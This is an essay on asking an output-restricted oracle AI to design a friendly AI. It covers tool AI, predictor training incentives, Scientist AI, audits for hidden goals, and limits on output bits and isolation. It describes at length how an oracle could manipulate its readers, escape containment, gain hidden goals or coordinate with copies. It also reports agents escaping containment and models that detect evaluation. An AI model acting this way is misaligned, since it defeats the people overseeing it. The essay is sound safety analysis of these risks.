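# Using an oracle AI that outputs only text, images or audio to design a friendly AI

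## The proposal: an AI that only answers, asked to design a friendly one

In writing about advanced artificial intelligence, an oracle is an AI that can affect the world only through its answers to questions. Advocates have suggested asking one for cancer drugs, engineering designs or forecasts of a policy's effects. They have also suggested asking it how to build a friendly AI, meaning an AI, possibly far more capable than people, whose goals and behaviour reliably serve human interests. In the most demanding version of the proposal, the oracle supplies a provably friendly design. This requires a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, the system meets a formal specification of friendliness, which states exactly what the system must do or must never do.

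People consider asking an oracle AI to design a friendly AI because designing one directly seems so hard. Programmers normally find faults in software by running it and fixing what breaks. This is dangerous with a very capable agent, a system that chooses its outputs for their effects on the world, because an agent with slightly wrong goals might do irreversible damage or prevent its own correction before anyone noticed. The goals therefore have to be right before the system acts, and nobody knows how to write them down. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) discussed an AI whose makers reinforce it with human smiles. The makers have happy people in mind, but tiny molecular smiley faces might satisfy the same criterion. People want survival, autonomy, pleasure, company and much else, and a goal that covers only some of these gives a powerful system no reason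 to preserve the rest.

A proof does not remove this difficulty, because it shows only that a design meets its specification. If the specification omits something people care about, a valid proof would certify a harmful machine.

### What "only media" rules out and what it leaves in

An oracle limited to text, images and audio has no motors or robot arms, no network connection, and no way to run code on other machines. An essay on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, excerpted in the blog post *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?*, describes an oracle as a computer cluster whose only tool is a small speaker or a text channel. The essay traces the name to the Oracle of Delphi, the priestess who passed on Apollo's wisdom in cryptic verse.

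The oracle can still output anything a person can read, see or hear, such as a proof, a circuit diagram, the recipe for a virus, a moving speech, or the complete source code of another AI. It cannot run that code, but it can print it, and the code will run if somebody decides to type it in. Michael Wilson, a participant in an early mailing-list debate on the subject, pointed out a problem with asking for plans of any kind. Whoever carries out the plan becomes the oracle's intermediary, so the oracle shapes the world to the extent that the person obeys it.

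The output channel is the route by which answers reach people, and its size is the number of different answers it allows. A channel for one yes-or-no reply allows two answers. Ten printed pages of 3,000 characters each, drawn from a set of 100 symbols, allow 10 to the power of 60,000. Restricting an oracle to text, images or audio therefore limits the kind of output but, by itself, hardly limits the amount. It also doesn't limit what information goes into the oracle. An oracle that cannot send anything over a network may still hold a copy of most of what people have published, and its builders have to decide separately what information to give it.

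The definition also idealises a physical machine. Some people wanted to give the AI an absolute rule against having any effect except through its answers. Yudkowsky replied that the currents in its processor and its spinning disks exert a gravitational pull on things outside the room. No physical computer could obey the rule, so the builders would have to say which effects count, which is part of the specification problem they had hoped to avoid.

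*Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists two alternatives to the oracle. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, while a sovereign pursues long-range objectives on its own. Bostrom argues that people who distrust a genie enough to confine it heavily may do better to ask an oracle for blueprints instead. He also thought that each of the three designs could more or less emulate the others. For example, a good oracle could tell its owners how to build a sovereign, and the friendly-AI proposal depends on this ability.

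### Where the proposal comes from

*Oracle AI*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, credits the name to Bostrom. By December 2005 people were already arguing over his idea on the mailing list SL4, where Bostrom (2005), in *Re: Passive AI*, sketched the kind of instruction he had in mind: find the most accurate answer you can within five seconds, using these circuits and these sources of information, and deliver it as a ten-page printout. He thought a goal like this looked easier to specify than remaking the world according to humanity's "extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. If rules could keep the machine from crude disasters, such as turning the universe into computing hardware, its owners could ask it for advice on developing more ambitious AI.

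Bostrom also argued that it might be easier to persuade whoever controls the first powerful AI to ask it a few wise questions than to build a friendly world-changing system straight away. Wilson had earlier called it hopelessly naive to make an oracle public, since some fool would soon ask it to design an AI that served private ends. He accepted, though, that careful researchers working in secret could use an oracle to lower the risk of a friendly-AI project. Bostrom answered that the problem of who controls it applies to every powerful AI, so it is not a particular objection to oracles.

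Bostrom also asked Yudkowsky directly whether it would make sense to build an oracle and question it about friendly AI. Yudkowsky replied that the oracle would be just as difficult to build. In the comments on *The Rhythm of Disagreement*, where Yudkowsky recalled the exchange, Bostrom described his position as modest. He thought the constraints needed to keep an oracle from catastrophic side effects might be substantially easier to specify than friendliness in general. He was not at all sure that they were, but no argument had yet convinced him that they weren't. A reader of *Dreams of Friendliness* proposed a smaller role for the oracle. People would design the friendly AI themselves, and an oracle built on the same theory would review the design. A bug that would be fatal in the full system might be survivable in the oracle, which could then point it out.

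In April 2011, LessWrong user Karl (2011) proposed a more mechanical version in *Is it possible to build a safe oracle AI?*. It used a predictor, a system that estimates what data will come next. The predictor would approximate Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction that weighs every program that could have produced the data so far and favours the shorter ones. In Karl's example, people would feed it the past publications of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on friendly AI, have it predict the future ones, and read them until one gave a complete theory of friendliness.

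To get such a predictor, Karl would start with a rough program for guessing the outputs of other programs. That program would guess which short program could do the same job best within a set number of steps. People would then run the chosen program, test it and repeat the process. Commenters asked how anyone could measure a candidate's accuracy without already having a good predictor. Karl replied that the current predictor would estimate the result of a test too long to run. One commenter doubted that the predictor's faults would ever be discovered this way. Even a flawless predictor might produce a wrong theory of friendliness, because an accurate forecast of a research paper includes the researchers' mistakes.

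The simplest statement of the intuition comes from a conversation the following month, published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011). Holden Karnofsky, its co-founder, argued that if someone can design a computer to calculate how the world would respond to different actions, they can design it to report the result instead of acting on it. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and funder of AI safety work, replied that the calculation has to be safe too. The following year, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) published the first long academic treatment of the subject, *Thinking inside the box*. They wrote that the ideal thing to ask an oracle for would be a simple, checkable version of friendly AI. They concluded that oracles in general are probably safer than unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous.

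### Two machines under one label

People who find the proposal reassuring sometimes call an oracle a glorified calculator, a label that fits two quite different machines.

"Oracle AI" can mean a system with no goals, which takes an input, carries out a fixed computation and halts. A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* compared such a system to GZIP, a common file-compression program, on an absurdly large computer: it takes in data, updates a probability distribution and stops. *Oracle AI* describes this sort of machine as a calculator of outputs based on inputs, and distinguishes three kinds by what they compute. A predictor gives probabilities for future data, a question-answerer responds to a particular question, and an advisor works out what people ought to do.

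"Oracle AI" can also mean an agent whose only goal is to answer well, which is the most natural reading of Bostrom's five-second, ten-page machine. Such an agent chooses the actions that lead to better answers, so its behaviour depends on which actions it counts as available. It could cause a disaster without any hostility towards people. Bostrom conceded that simply maximising the correctness and informativeness of answers is unworkable, since the machine might convert the whole Earth into hardware to calculate better. Yudkowsky imagined an agent that fills the universe with tiny users asking tiny, easy questions.

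The builders of the goalless system must show that nothing in its computation amounts to a search for ways of influencing the world. Yudkowsky doubts that a system strong enough to be useful could lack such a search. The builders of the answering agent must instead show that its goal stays within its limits of time, hardware and permitted outputs.

A pocket calculator is a poor comparison for an oracle asked to design a friendly AI. Bostrom counts calculators as oracles with superhuman skill in a narrow field, but a calculator is safe largely because its field is so narrow. The oracle's answer would contain little besides a plan for people to follow, which the product of two numbers cannot contain.

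### The plan in six steps

The proposal requires six steps, done in order, and it is safe only if each step meets a condition.

1. Build a system that can answer questions beyond human experts. It must have no aims that reach past the answer, and this must already hold while the builders are training and testing it.
2. Restrict its output to a chosen channel. Nothing may leak out by another route, and whatever comes through must not be able to harm or manipulate the people who receive it.
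3. Reward its answers, if the design involves rewards. The best score must come from answering truthfully, never from changing the reader or the world so that the answer scores well.
4. Ask the question. A correct answer to the words as written has to be something people would want, and the wording must not assume that the oracle already understands what "friendly" means.
5. Check the answer. People, or a program that verifies formal proofs, must be able to tell a sound design from one that only looks sound, without taking the oracle's word for it.
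6. Use the answer to build the friendly AI. The running system has to match the design that passed the check, and the specification behind the proof has to capture what people actually care about.

Strength at one step can make up for some weakness at another. If the check is good enough to catch any bad design, a sloppy reward does little more than waste time. But a human check begins with somebody reading the answer, and a manipulative message takes effect as it is read. No check can make up for an escape at the building step, because the machine is then no longer an oracle.

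### The perfect battery

An exchange on LessWrong shows how quickly a harmless request runs into these conditions. One participant imagined a superintelligent AI in a box whose only goal was to produce one piece of text, due in a week, that would explain to any reader how to make a perfect battery. The participant asked how that could kill anyone.

Another replied with four short stories that all finish with the end of the world. In one, the AI says it lacks information and asks for equipment. Its owner refuses but agrees to run experiments for it. The owner checks each list of instructions and finds nothing wrong, but after a few rounds has done something catastrophic. In another, the AI asks what "perfect" means and then offers a battery that needs a trillion dollars and a factory in orbit. It suggests that more computing power would help, and it talks to the engineer who comes to install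 the extra computing power. A third AI draws its owner into conversation about a failed battery business and a hated competitor. The fourth asks for nothing and prints a 23-megabyte document with factory blueprints and programs for all the machine tools, and people build the factory.

The first participant objected that an AI with no interest in anything after the week ended would not hold out for more resources. It would give its best answer, even if that was a poor battery or a passage copied from Wikipedia. The participant thought the AIs that manipulate the engineer and the bitter owner were real but solvable security problems, and ended by asking whether an oracle could be used to build an aligned AI, one whose goals match people's own. The storyteller conceded the objection as it applied to the story about the experiments.

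The objection does not apply to the blueprints. The AI in that story follows the rules by delivering one text, on the subject, and never asking for anything. The harm comes from people building something they do not understand, and a design for a friendly AI would reach its readers in much the same form. The storyteller noted that the owner could limit the answers to "yes", "no" and "not sure", which would be safer but much less useful. The storyteller also noted that anyone with competitors would feel constant pressure to loosen the limits again.

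Others in the thread disagreed about the one-week deadline. One thought that it gives the AI a reason to escape early, gather resources and deal with anyone who plans to switch it off, because the AI can always get closer to "perfect". The first participant answered that the AI has nothing left to gain once the text is finished. Someone else accepted that an AI with such a short horizon would kill nobody, if people can create one.

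## Building a system that answers without goals of its own

Holden Karnofsky thought that an AI far more capable than a route planner could still answer questions without having motives of its own. He called this tool AI in a May 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, and *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces that part of the critique. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the term to discussions he had with Jaan Tallinn in 2011. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. It has no score that would go up if it tricked the user. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another.

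Karnofsky compared the instructions for a tool with those for an agent. Both first calculate which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed body of data. A tool then displays that action, along with the predicted intermediate outcomes and other actions that scored well, while an agent carries the action out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have listed its candidate answers with their scores.

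Karnofsky distinguished a tool from the oracles he had read about, which were either hostile agents locked in a box or agents with the goal of answering helpfully. A tool has no goal that people must contain or get right. It may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to display its results deceptively. He also thought a general-purpose tool could help so much with designing a friendly AI that it would make the existing theory moot. People could inspect its reasoning and use it to test a proposed goal before giving that goal to an agent.

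*Tools versus agents* illustrates the distinction with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. It comes up with two plans: kill everybody, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. With a tool, a person sees both plans before either is carried out and can reject the first. This works as long as the person can tell that the first plan is lethal, which depends heavily on how well the tool summarises each plan's effects.

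### Finding an answer is a search

Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued against goalless answerers four years earlier, in *Dreams of Friendliness*. Even someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" had to want to answer, own a watch and have learned to turn their head, though they don't feel that any goal was involved. A machine answering a hard question must likewise choose what information to gather, how to condense it and which possible reply to give. Nearly all possible replies are useless, so finding a superhuman one takes powerful optimisation, a process that reliably hits a small target in a very large space. Yudkowsky concluded that the goal of answering questions would produce the subgoals of getting better problem-solving methods, better code and more information.

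Karnofsky found this vague. He pointed out that ordinary software optimises all the time, and does so in tool mode. Yudkowsky's longer response, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), therefore started from the map program.

A route planner checks only some of the possible routes. A standard method, A* search, extends the most promising partial routes first, using a rough estimate of the distance still to go. A faster variant no longer guarantees the best route, only one within a known factor of the best. The route it returns therefore depends on the details of the algorithm as well as on the scores. With harder problems, the algorithm matters more. Anyone can check a proposed solution to a Rubik's Cube, but researchers took about 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in at most 20. They had to work out the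 structure of the problem and write new code, because thinking about cubes in the ordinary way was not enough. Yudkowsky argued that to outdo humanity at such problems, a machine must be able to do original research and write its own programs.

Yudkowsky then went through a short program that Karnofsky had sketched. The program works out what the user wants, runs through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, and reports the action with the highest score. He counted four parts that nobody had explained how to build: the understanding of what the user wants, the model of the world, the method for finding good plans without trying them all, and the report to the user.

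He thought the report contained a trap, though it sounds the easiest of the four. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why a pawn has to move, the true answer is a tree of billions of positions. If an oracle outputs a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein folds as predicted. After a dozen answers they have to take on faith, the users might require that plans be understandable. The program then has to choose explanations for their effect on the reader. A commenter, Viliam_Bur, had given an example of where that can lead, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that death is certain and close, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. Another problem is that a false statement might score best if answers are scored only by how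 well things turn out, as the machine defines "well".

### Where the arguments go through

How much of this applies to Karnofsky's tool depends on which options its search includes. A chess program can examine billions of positions without trying to acquire a faster processor, because it compares only chess moves. Acquiring data or hardware becomes a subgoal only if the search includes ways of acquiring them. Karnofsky's tool takes its data as fixed. If more data would help, it prints what to collect and why, and people decide whether to collect it. Karnofsky would let it skip human review of a particular step only after that step had worked as intended for some time. He seems to be right at least that the 2008 argument does not apply to a program with fixed data, hardware and running time.

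The worry that the builders will end up with an agent is stronger if they can reach the required ability only by letting the program rewrite itself. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that a superhuman oracle could be built without self-improvement. Karnofsky answered that a tool could take part in a self-improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds and yields a new tool. But a process that searches for more capable programs may find an agent before it stops, and limiting the number of rounds doesn't prevent that.

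The argument about explanations holds even if data, hardware and time are all fixed, as long as the score depends on what happens in the reader's mind or afterwards. A commenter on Karnofsky's critique traced the problem to the prediction step. The program might predict what happens if people carry out an action, or what happens if the computer outputs that action. The difference hardly matters for a driving route, but it matters a great deal for a long document about how to build an AI, because the second prediction includes the effect of the document's power to persuade.

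Someone can also turn a faultless tool into an agent. In emails after their call, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*) discussed a two-line program that predicts the result of a hypothetical action and prints it. Tallinn imagined a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the predictor for data packets that would reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere if sent over the internet, and then sends them. Karnofsky agreed that the predictor would be enormously dangerous, but he was more worried about a person using it to take control of the world.

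In the same emails, Karnofsky doubted that anyone could produce a general intelligence by trial and error, since the program would seem to need a perfect simulation of the world to learn in. He expected people to understand intelligence first and then write the algorithm themselves. AI developed differently. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from a nonprofit working on safer designs, says developers usually train a system to imitate vast amounts of human writing, then reward it for answers that users approve of. Since nobody writes the resulting algorithm by hand, nobody can read the code to confirm that it only calculates, and whether the system has goals depends on what the training produced.

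### Advisors, question-answerers and predictors

Of the three kinds of goalless oracle on the LessWrong page *Oracle AI*, some are more plausible than others.

An advisor can't say what people ought to do without a full account of human values and of how to act on them, which friendly-AI researchers lack. Writers on the subject call such a task FAI-complete, meaning that nobody can do it safely without first solving friendly AI.

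A question-answering system that can answer "What ought we to do?" is an advisor. If it can't answer, it also can't tell which of its own recommendations are safe, because safety depends on what people value. People could still use it by judging its answers themselves, as they do with search engines, which have no grasp of human values. Drug regulators, for example, would stop a cancer cure that worked by killing every cell in the body. A system without goals might propose a dangerous drug by mistake, as a human chemist might, but it would not design the drug to get past the regulators. People reviewing a design for a friendly AI, however, would have very little experience to draw on.

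A predictor has the best claim to being a mere calculator, but the claim depends on how the builders train it. Suppose the model gives the prediction m(x) in situation x, that y is what really happened, and that ℓ is the penalty for the error. Ordinary training on records looks for a model with a low average value of

ℓ(m(x), y)

over cases that were complete before training began. No prediction can alter y, so the only way to lower the penalty is to predict better. Now suppose that the builders score the model on events that happen after people have read its predictions. The outcome depends on the model, and the quantity to reduce becomes

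ℓ(m(x), y(m)).

The model can reduce its prediction error by predicting better or by making the world easier to predict, for instance with predictions that come true because people read them. Any system that builders reward for results, such as a chatbot rewarded for pleasing its users, has a similar incentive to influence the world.

Many real projects fall between the two. If the builders retrain a predictor every month on fresh data, the data will contain the effects of last month's predictions. The training still fits the new model to those data without rewarding predictions for having changed them, so this is closer to the first case, as long as nobody selects models by how well things went after release.

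### How a predictor might acquire goals anyway

Training a model on finished records removes the reward for influencing the world, but the model might still develop goals. To predict well across many subjects, it has to manage its own computation, choosing which parts of the input to use, which calculation to run first and when to stop. Training tunes these choices towards accuracy. If the model became able to exploit a flaw in its computer to get more processing time, using the flaw to improve its predictions would be a natural extension of what it already does. On this argument, the generality that makes a predictor valuable also pushes it towards pursuing accuracy by any means available. Nobody can be sure, either, how a model will behave in circumstances unlike its training data, which would include having greater-than-human ability.

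There are two good objections to this. First, gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a network in many small steps, each of which reduces its errors on the records. A network that had only partly learned to scheme would sometimes mistake training for real use and sacrifice accuracy for influence, and later steps would weaken whatever caused the error. Second, a model that predicts perfectly in training and crashes on release fits the records just as well as one that predicts perfectly and then tries to take over the world. Fitting the records therefore doesn't explain why goal-seeking would appear rather than some other behaviour that training never tests.

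People who worry about this can reply that a weak goal-directed predictor behaves just like a harmless one, so training does not select against it. By the time it can act differently, it can also recognise when it is in training. This explains how a goal could survive but not why one would form. The only argument that one would form is the argument from generality, which is a plausibility argument rather than a proof.

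*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes (January 2023), describes several policies that would all fit the same historical data but then behave differently. The safest is what they call a consequence-blind oracle, which ignores the effects of its own prediction when choosing what to predict. The data contain no cases in which the oracle's prediction affected the outcome, so they don't favour a policy that ignores these effects over one that considers them.

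Oracles can differ in whether they treat each prediction in isolation, a property known as myopia. An oracle that maximises its total accuracy over every question it will ever get benefits from a rapid stream of easy questions, and might distort its answers to bring one about. An oracle that minimises its total inaccuracy would do best with no questions at all. An oracle whose goal is for its forecasts to prove right has a reason to help them come true once it has made them. All three would look like a myopic oracle on the training records.

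Myopia may not be enough either, because a myopic oracle might treat its own answer as evidence about how its copies will answer other questions. It could then accept a slightly worse score now, because this indicates that the copies are making similar sacrifices that help it. Rubi and Johannes expect such oracles to be better at slow, subtle manipulation than those that consider only what their predictions cause.

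Rubi and Johannes suggested that training might settle on an honest policy because it is simpler. An oracle that reports its honest estimates and one that maximises its score both have to calculate the probabilities first. The maximiser must then also work out what to report, which gains it nothing in training. They thought it at least plausible that myopia arises by default, but unlikely that full blindness to consequences does. They knew of no way to make either more likely, and of no current method for confirming that an oracle is myopic.

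### An oracle with no concept of itself

Steve Byrnes (2019) proposed designing an oracle to be blind to consequences. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a system that learns to fill in missing pieces of data from the whole internet but has no concept of "me" in its model of the world. It might learn from news stories that an AI project is running on a certain supercomputer in Mexico without concluding that it is that project. A system that does not represent itself as something that affects the world has no basis for planning to affect it, so Byrnes thought manipulation and self-preservation would be impossible.

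People would have to phrase their questions to suit the system. To find a cancer treatment, they would ask for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure in the next ten years, and then try that cure. Once newspapers had reported this success, a question about Alzheimer's disease might produce a scenario in which scientists in Mexico ask their oracle for a cure. Byrnes would therefore ask for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to any AI oracle. He also suggested using the oracle to help design a safe AI agent, which is close to the plan discussed here.

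Even this oracle could do harm. Byrnes imagined users asking for a cure and getting a description of events that lead up to a plague. They reject it and ask for the next scenario. That one looks excellent, but it also includes a plague, which the description omits as an irrelevant detail. Byrnes thought follow-up questions about side effects would deal with this, because the answers might be wrong but would not be manipulative.

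The difficulty with a self-unaware oracle is building one. Byrnes first wrote that any fixed computation would be self-unaware, but later withdrew the claim. He had also offered Solomonoff induction, the mathematical ideal of prediction, as a clear example, but then conceded that it works by choosing a predictive program, and that the chosen program might well contain a model of itself. A commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably not seek goals, but said that nobody knows how to make one. A system that affects the world predicts it better if it models its own effects, so training for accuracy tends to make the system self-aware.

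Filtering the data to keep out all traces of the system's influence looks no easier. Another commenter had worked for a company that sold advertising insights. The company had removed personal details from its customer records to the European legal standard, but later found that it could still narrow any record down to about three people. Byrnes preferred to keep the system from knowing about its own internal operations, which he saw as a hardware and software security problem. The problem has become more pressing in current systems, since researchers have found models that can detect when someone is evaluating them.

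### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has made the most developed attempt at a goalless predictor. He founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. He and his colleagues blame ordinary training, because a system that imitates human writing may also imitate human drives, and one rewarded for approved answers learns to influence the people who approve them.

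They first proposed their alternative, Scientist AI, in 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for its safety. The first step is to rewrite the training data. If a Flat Earth Society page claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the rewritten data states only that the society made this claim in 2025. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proved statements are written as plain facts. A model trained on this data has to explain why people wrote what they did, rather than imitate them.

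A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate how probable statements are. It starts from a prior, a broad initial weighting of possible causal models of the world that favours simpler ones. The data shift the weight towards the models that explain them best. The result is the posterior, P(y | x), the probability of statement y in context x given all the data. Training pushes the Predictor's estimate, Q(y | x), towards this posterior. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer generates statements that might account for y. The Predictor estimates the probability of each one, and the system averages over them. For every record that somebody claimed X, the Explainer has to include "X is true" among the possible explanations. For a mathematical conjecture, it might generate a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence than a direct guess.

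Ordinary program code controls which answers the system releases. Before releasing an answer, the code uses the Predictor to estimate how much doing so would raise the chance of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase exceeds a set threshold, the system gives no answer.

Bengio and colleagues claim that training does not give the Predictor any preference about the effects of its answers. The updates depend only on the prior and a fixed set of data. No one rewards an answer for its effects or chooses among saved versions of the network by how they performed after release. They call this consequence-invariance. The Predictor still represents goals, because it has to model people, who have them.

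A toy example in the paper shows that consequence invariance rules out some goals but not others. A number goes up or down by one at each step. Whatever probability of "up" the Predictor outputs becomes the true probability, within limits of one quarter and three quarters, so the Predictor could steer the number. But the set-up is symmetrical around zero, and a consequence-invariant predictor must respect that symmetry. If it pushes the number up at 2, it must push it down equally hard at −2. It therefore can't steer towards 5, which would mean pushing up at both, but it could still steer towards 0 by pushing down at 2 and up at −2. Bengio and colleagues require the symmetry only of the training process, because a half-trained predictor will break it through ordinary errors.

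The central theorem limits the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

All possible predictors can be grouped by how far they fall short of the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training has favoured any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. With invented figures, if one in a billion predictors in each group is dangerous, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

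The inequality is useful only if C and R are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but do not prove. They expect R to be small because the harms they consider require either many underestimates of danger that fit together or a few enormous ones, and random errors rarely produce either. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal about consequences. The argument from generality directly challenges this second expectation. If the internal machinery that makes a network accurate also tends to make it goal-directed, training could favour goal-directed networks without ever rewarding a consequence. Bengio and colleagues allow for this kind of accidental correlation and call its size C, but how large it actually is remains an empirical question.

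The theorem is also a poor fit for the task of designing a friendly AI. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing time, which could include wrongly judging a design to be safe. The Predictor only assigns probabilities to statements, so somebody has to write a program that generates candidate designs and uses the Predictor to score them. This arrangement is Karnofsky's tool with a better account of where the scores come from. If the program also acts on the scores, it is Tallinn's master program. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover the safety of agents built around the Predictor, deliberate misuse, or the interaction of several Predictors.

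The engineering also has gaps. The paper specifies what rewriting the data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for doing it. Most human writing consists of claims rather than measurements, so the Predictor would seldom see the plain factual form outside science and mathematics, and might handle it badly on other subjects. Bengio and colleagues reply that including "X is true" among the explanations trains the Predictor on factual statements about every subject, but they say tests must confirm that this works. *AI Safety* (2026) presents Scientist AI as one layer of a larger safety architecture. In its example, an AI agent proposes a software patch, the Predictor forecasts the consequences, and a separate layer compares the forecast with preset limits before anything happens.

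By late 2026 LawZero had a theorem and substantial funding. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reported that in September Canada committed 150 million Canadian dollars to the project and Germany announced 100 million euros. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that estimates the risk of other AI systems' actions and blocks the dangerous ones. This task is much easier than designing a friendly AI, and it should provide the first evidence of whether a predictor of this kind is accurate and has no goals of its own.

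### Checking for goals that nobody put in

The builder of a predictor can begin by auditing its training. The builder can check the code and logs to see whether any reward depended on the effects of an answer, whether anyone chose between versions based on their results after release, and whether the system keeps any memory between questions. This is the most dependable check available because it concerns what people wrote and did. It can rule out goals that the builders rewarded, but not goals that arose by accident.

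For those, the builder has to examine behaviour. Bengio and colleagues point out that intention leaves a statistical trace, because a system with an aim keeps producing an outcome that unaimed errors would almost never produce. A builder could collect thousands of forecasts with known results and look for errors that all lean the same way, especially in estimates of harm, since a predictor without an aim should err in many directions. But a model that can recognise a test may behave well during it, and the builder has to guess which outcome the errors might favour. Bengio and colleagues concede that consequence-invariance is difficult to certify from behaviour alone.

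Auditors can also look for hidden goals in the Explainer's statements, which are in ordinary language and feed into the final probability. If the stated reasons don't support the conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent, and training penalises inconsistency. A hidden goal could still be in parts of the network that the statements don't reveal. Getting a model to report what it internally represents, rather than something that merely looks right, is a general problem that researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues say that their design only partly solves this problem. They argue that a hidden goal would still have to distort many safety estimates in a coordinated way, and they rely on the theorem for that.

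The remaining option is to examine the network's internal activity directly, as interpretability researchers do. Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), reported that fully explaining how a model works had proved difficult, and that the team was turning to safety work intended to produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable text have been more successful, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on them, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to serve as the main defence. A builder could use such a tool to catch a hidden goal, but failing to find one would not show that the oracle has none.

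## Restricting the output: single bits, fixed lists, text, images and audio

A builder who cannot rule out that an oracle has a hidden goal can still limit how much it could do to pursue that goal, usually by restricting its output. Allowing only text, images or audio hardly limits how much information the oracle can send, so the builder also has to limit the output's size, measured in bits. An output of n bits allows 2ⁿ different answers.

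### What each format can carry

A yes-or-no answer is 1 bit. A choice from a list of 32 answers is 5 bits, since 2⁵ = 32. A probability given to three figures can take about a thousand values, which is 10 bits.

A page of text can carry far more information. If it has 3,000 characters drawn from a set of 100 symbols, each character carries up to 6.6 bits and the page up to about 20,000. A good compression program can store a page of ordinary English in about 6,000 bits because English is predictable, but an oracle doesn't have to write ordinary English unless somebody checks that it does. The ten-page printout that Bostrom had in mind in 2005 could hold up to about 200,000 bits.

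An uncompressed colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, holds about 25 million bits. A minute of mono sound at CD quality, at 44,100 samples per second and 16 bits per sample, holds about 42 million.

Listeners take in very little of the data in an audio recording. A minute of speech contains roughly 150 words, which would need about 6,000 bits as text. The recording has room for some 7,000 times as much, and a listener can't tell what the rest contains. A builder who wants speech would therefore do better to have the oracle print the words and let an ordinary speech program read them aloud. Similarly, a separate drawing program can produce diagrams from a short list of labelled boxes and arrows. This loses almost nothing, since a design for an AI consists of text, mathematics and code.

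A limit on the size of each answer is weak without a limit on the total, because small answers add up. A series of n yes-or-no answers can select any one of 2ⁿ messages, so ten answers allow 1,024 possible messages and twenty allow more than a million. An oracle that answered one yes-or-no question a minute, day and night, could dictate a full page in two weeks and Bostrom's ten pages in under five months.

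How dangerous the total is depends partly on the questions. If people ask for a document one letter at a time, they still end up reading text the oracle wrote. If they ask 20,000 unrelated factual questions, nobody will assemble the answers into a message, but the oracle can still use any of the answers to mislead them. The count also has to include everything the oracle controls. If it can choose when or whether to reply, that choice carries information too, so a separate program should release every answer at a fixed time.

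### Why a narrow channel is safer

A short calculation shows how much protection a small list gives. Suppose people picked an answer from the list at random and acted on it exactly as if the oracle had given it. Call the chance that this leads to disaster p. If the list has N answers, p is the average of the risks of all N. One answer can't be more than N times as risky as the average, so however cleverly and maliciously the oracle chooses,

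chance of disaster ≤ N × p = 2ⁿ × p.

A one-bit oracle can therefore at most double the risk of tossing a coin and believing the result. This holds even if the oracle knows things that people don't, as long as p accounts for people's uncertainty.

The protection shrinks quickly as the oracle gives more or longer answers. Suppose random answers would lead to disaster one time in a billion. A choice from 32 answers raises the upper limit on the probability of disaster to about one in 31 million, and a series of 20 yes-or-no answers raises it to about one in a thousand. With 30 yes-or-no answers, the inequality no longer guarantees anything. A page of text multiplies the limit by 2 to the power of 20,000. The worst page an oracle could write may be dangerous even though a random page is harmless gibberish.

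The calculation also shows that a narrow channel is safe for questions where people could tolerate any of the possible answers being wrong. Nobody should let a one-bit oracle decide whether to switch on an untested AI, for the same reason that nobody should decide it by tossing a coin.

### Isolation, resets, time limits and ignorance

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed several restrictions, including limits on the output. Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) covers the same topics more briefly and considers what each restriction fails to prevent.

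The first step is to isolate the oracle physically. Besides leaving out motors and network connections, the builders might put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, inside a concrete bunker. Armstrong prefers crude barriers to clever ones because an oracle might defeat an advanced electronic lock but could not physically break down a wall. Isolation rules out every plan that requires the oracle to manufacture something itself, which he considers a real gain. It does not restrict the oracle's answers, because people carry those out of the bunker.

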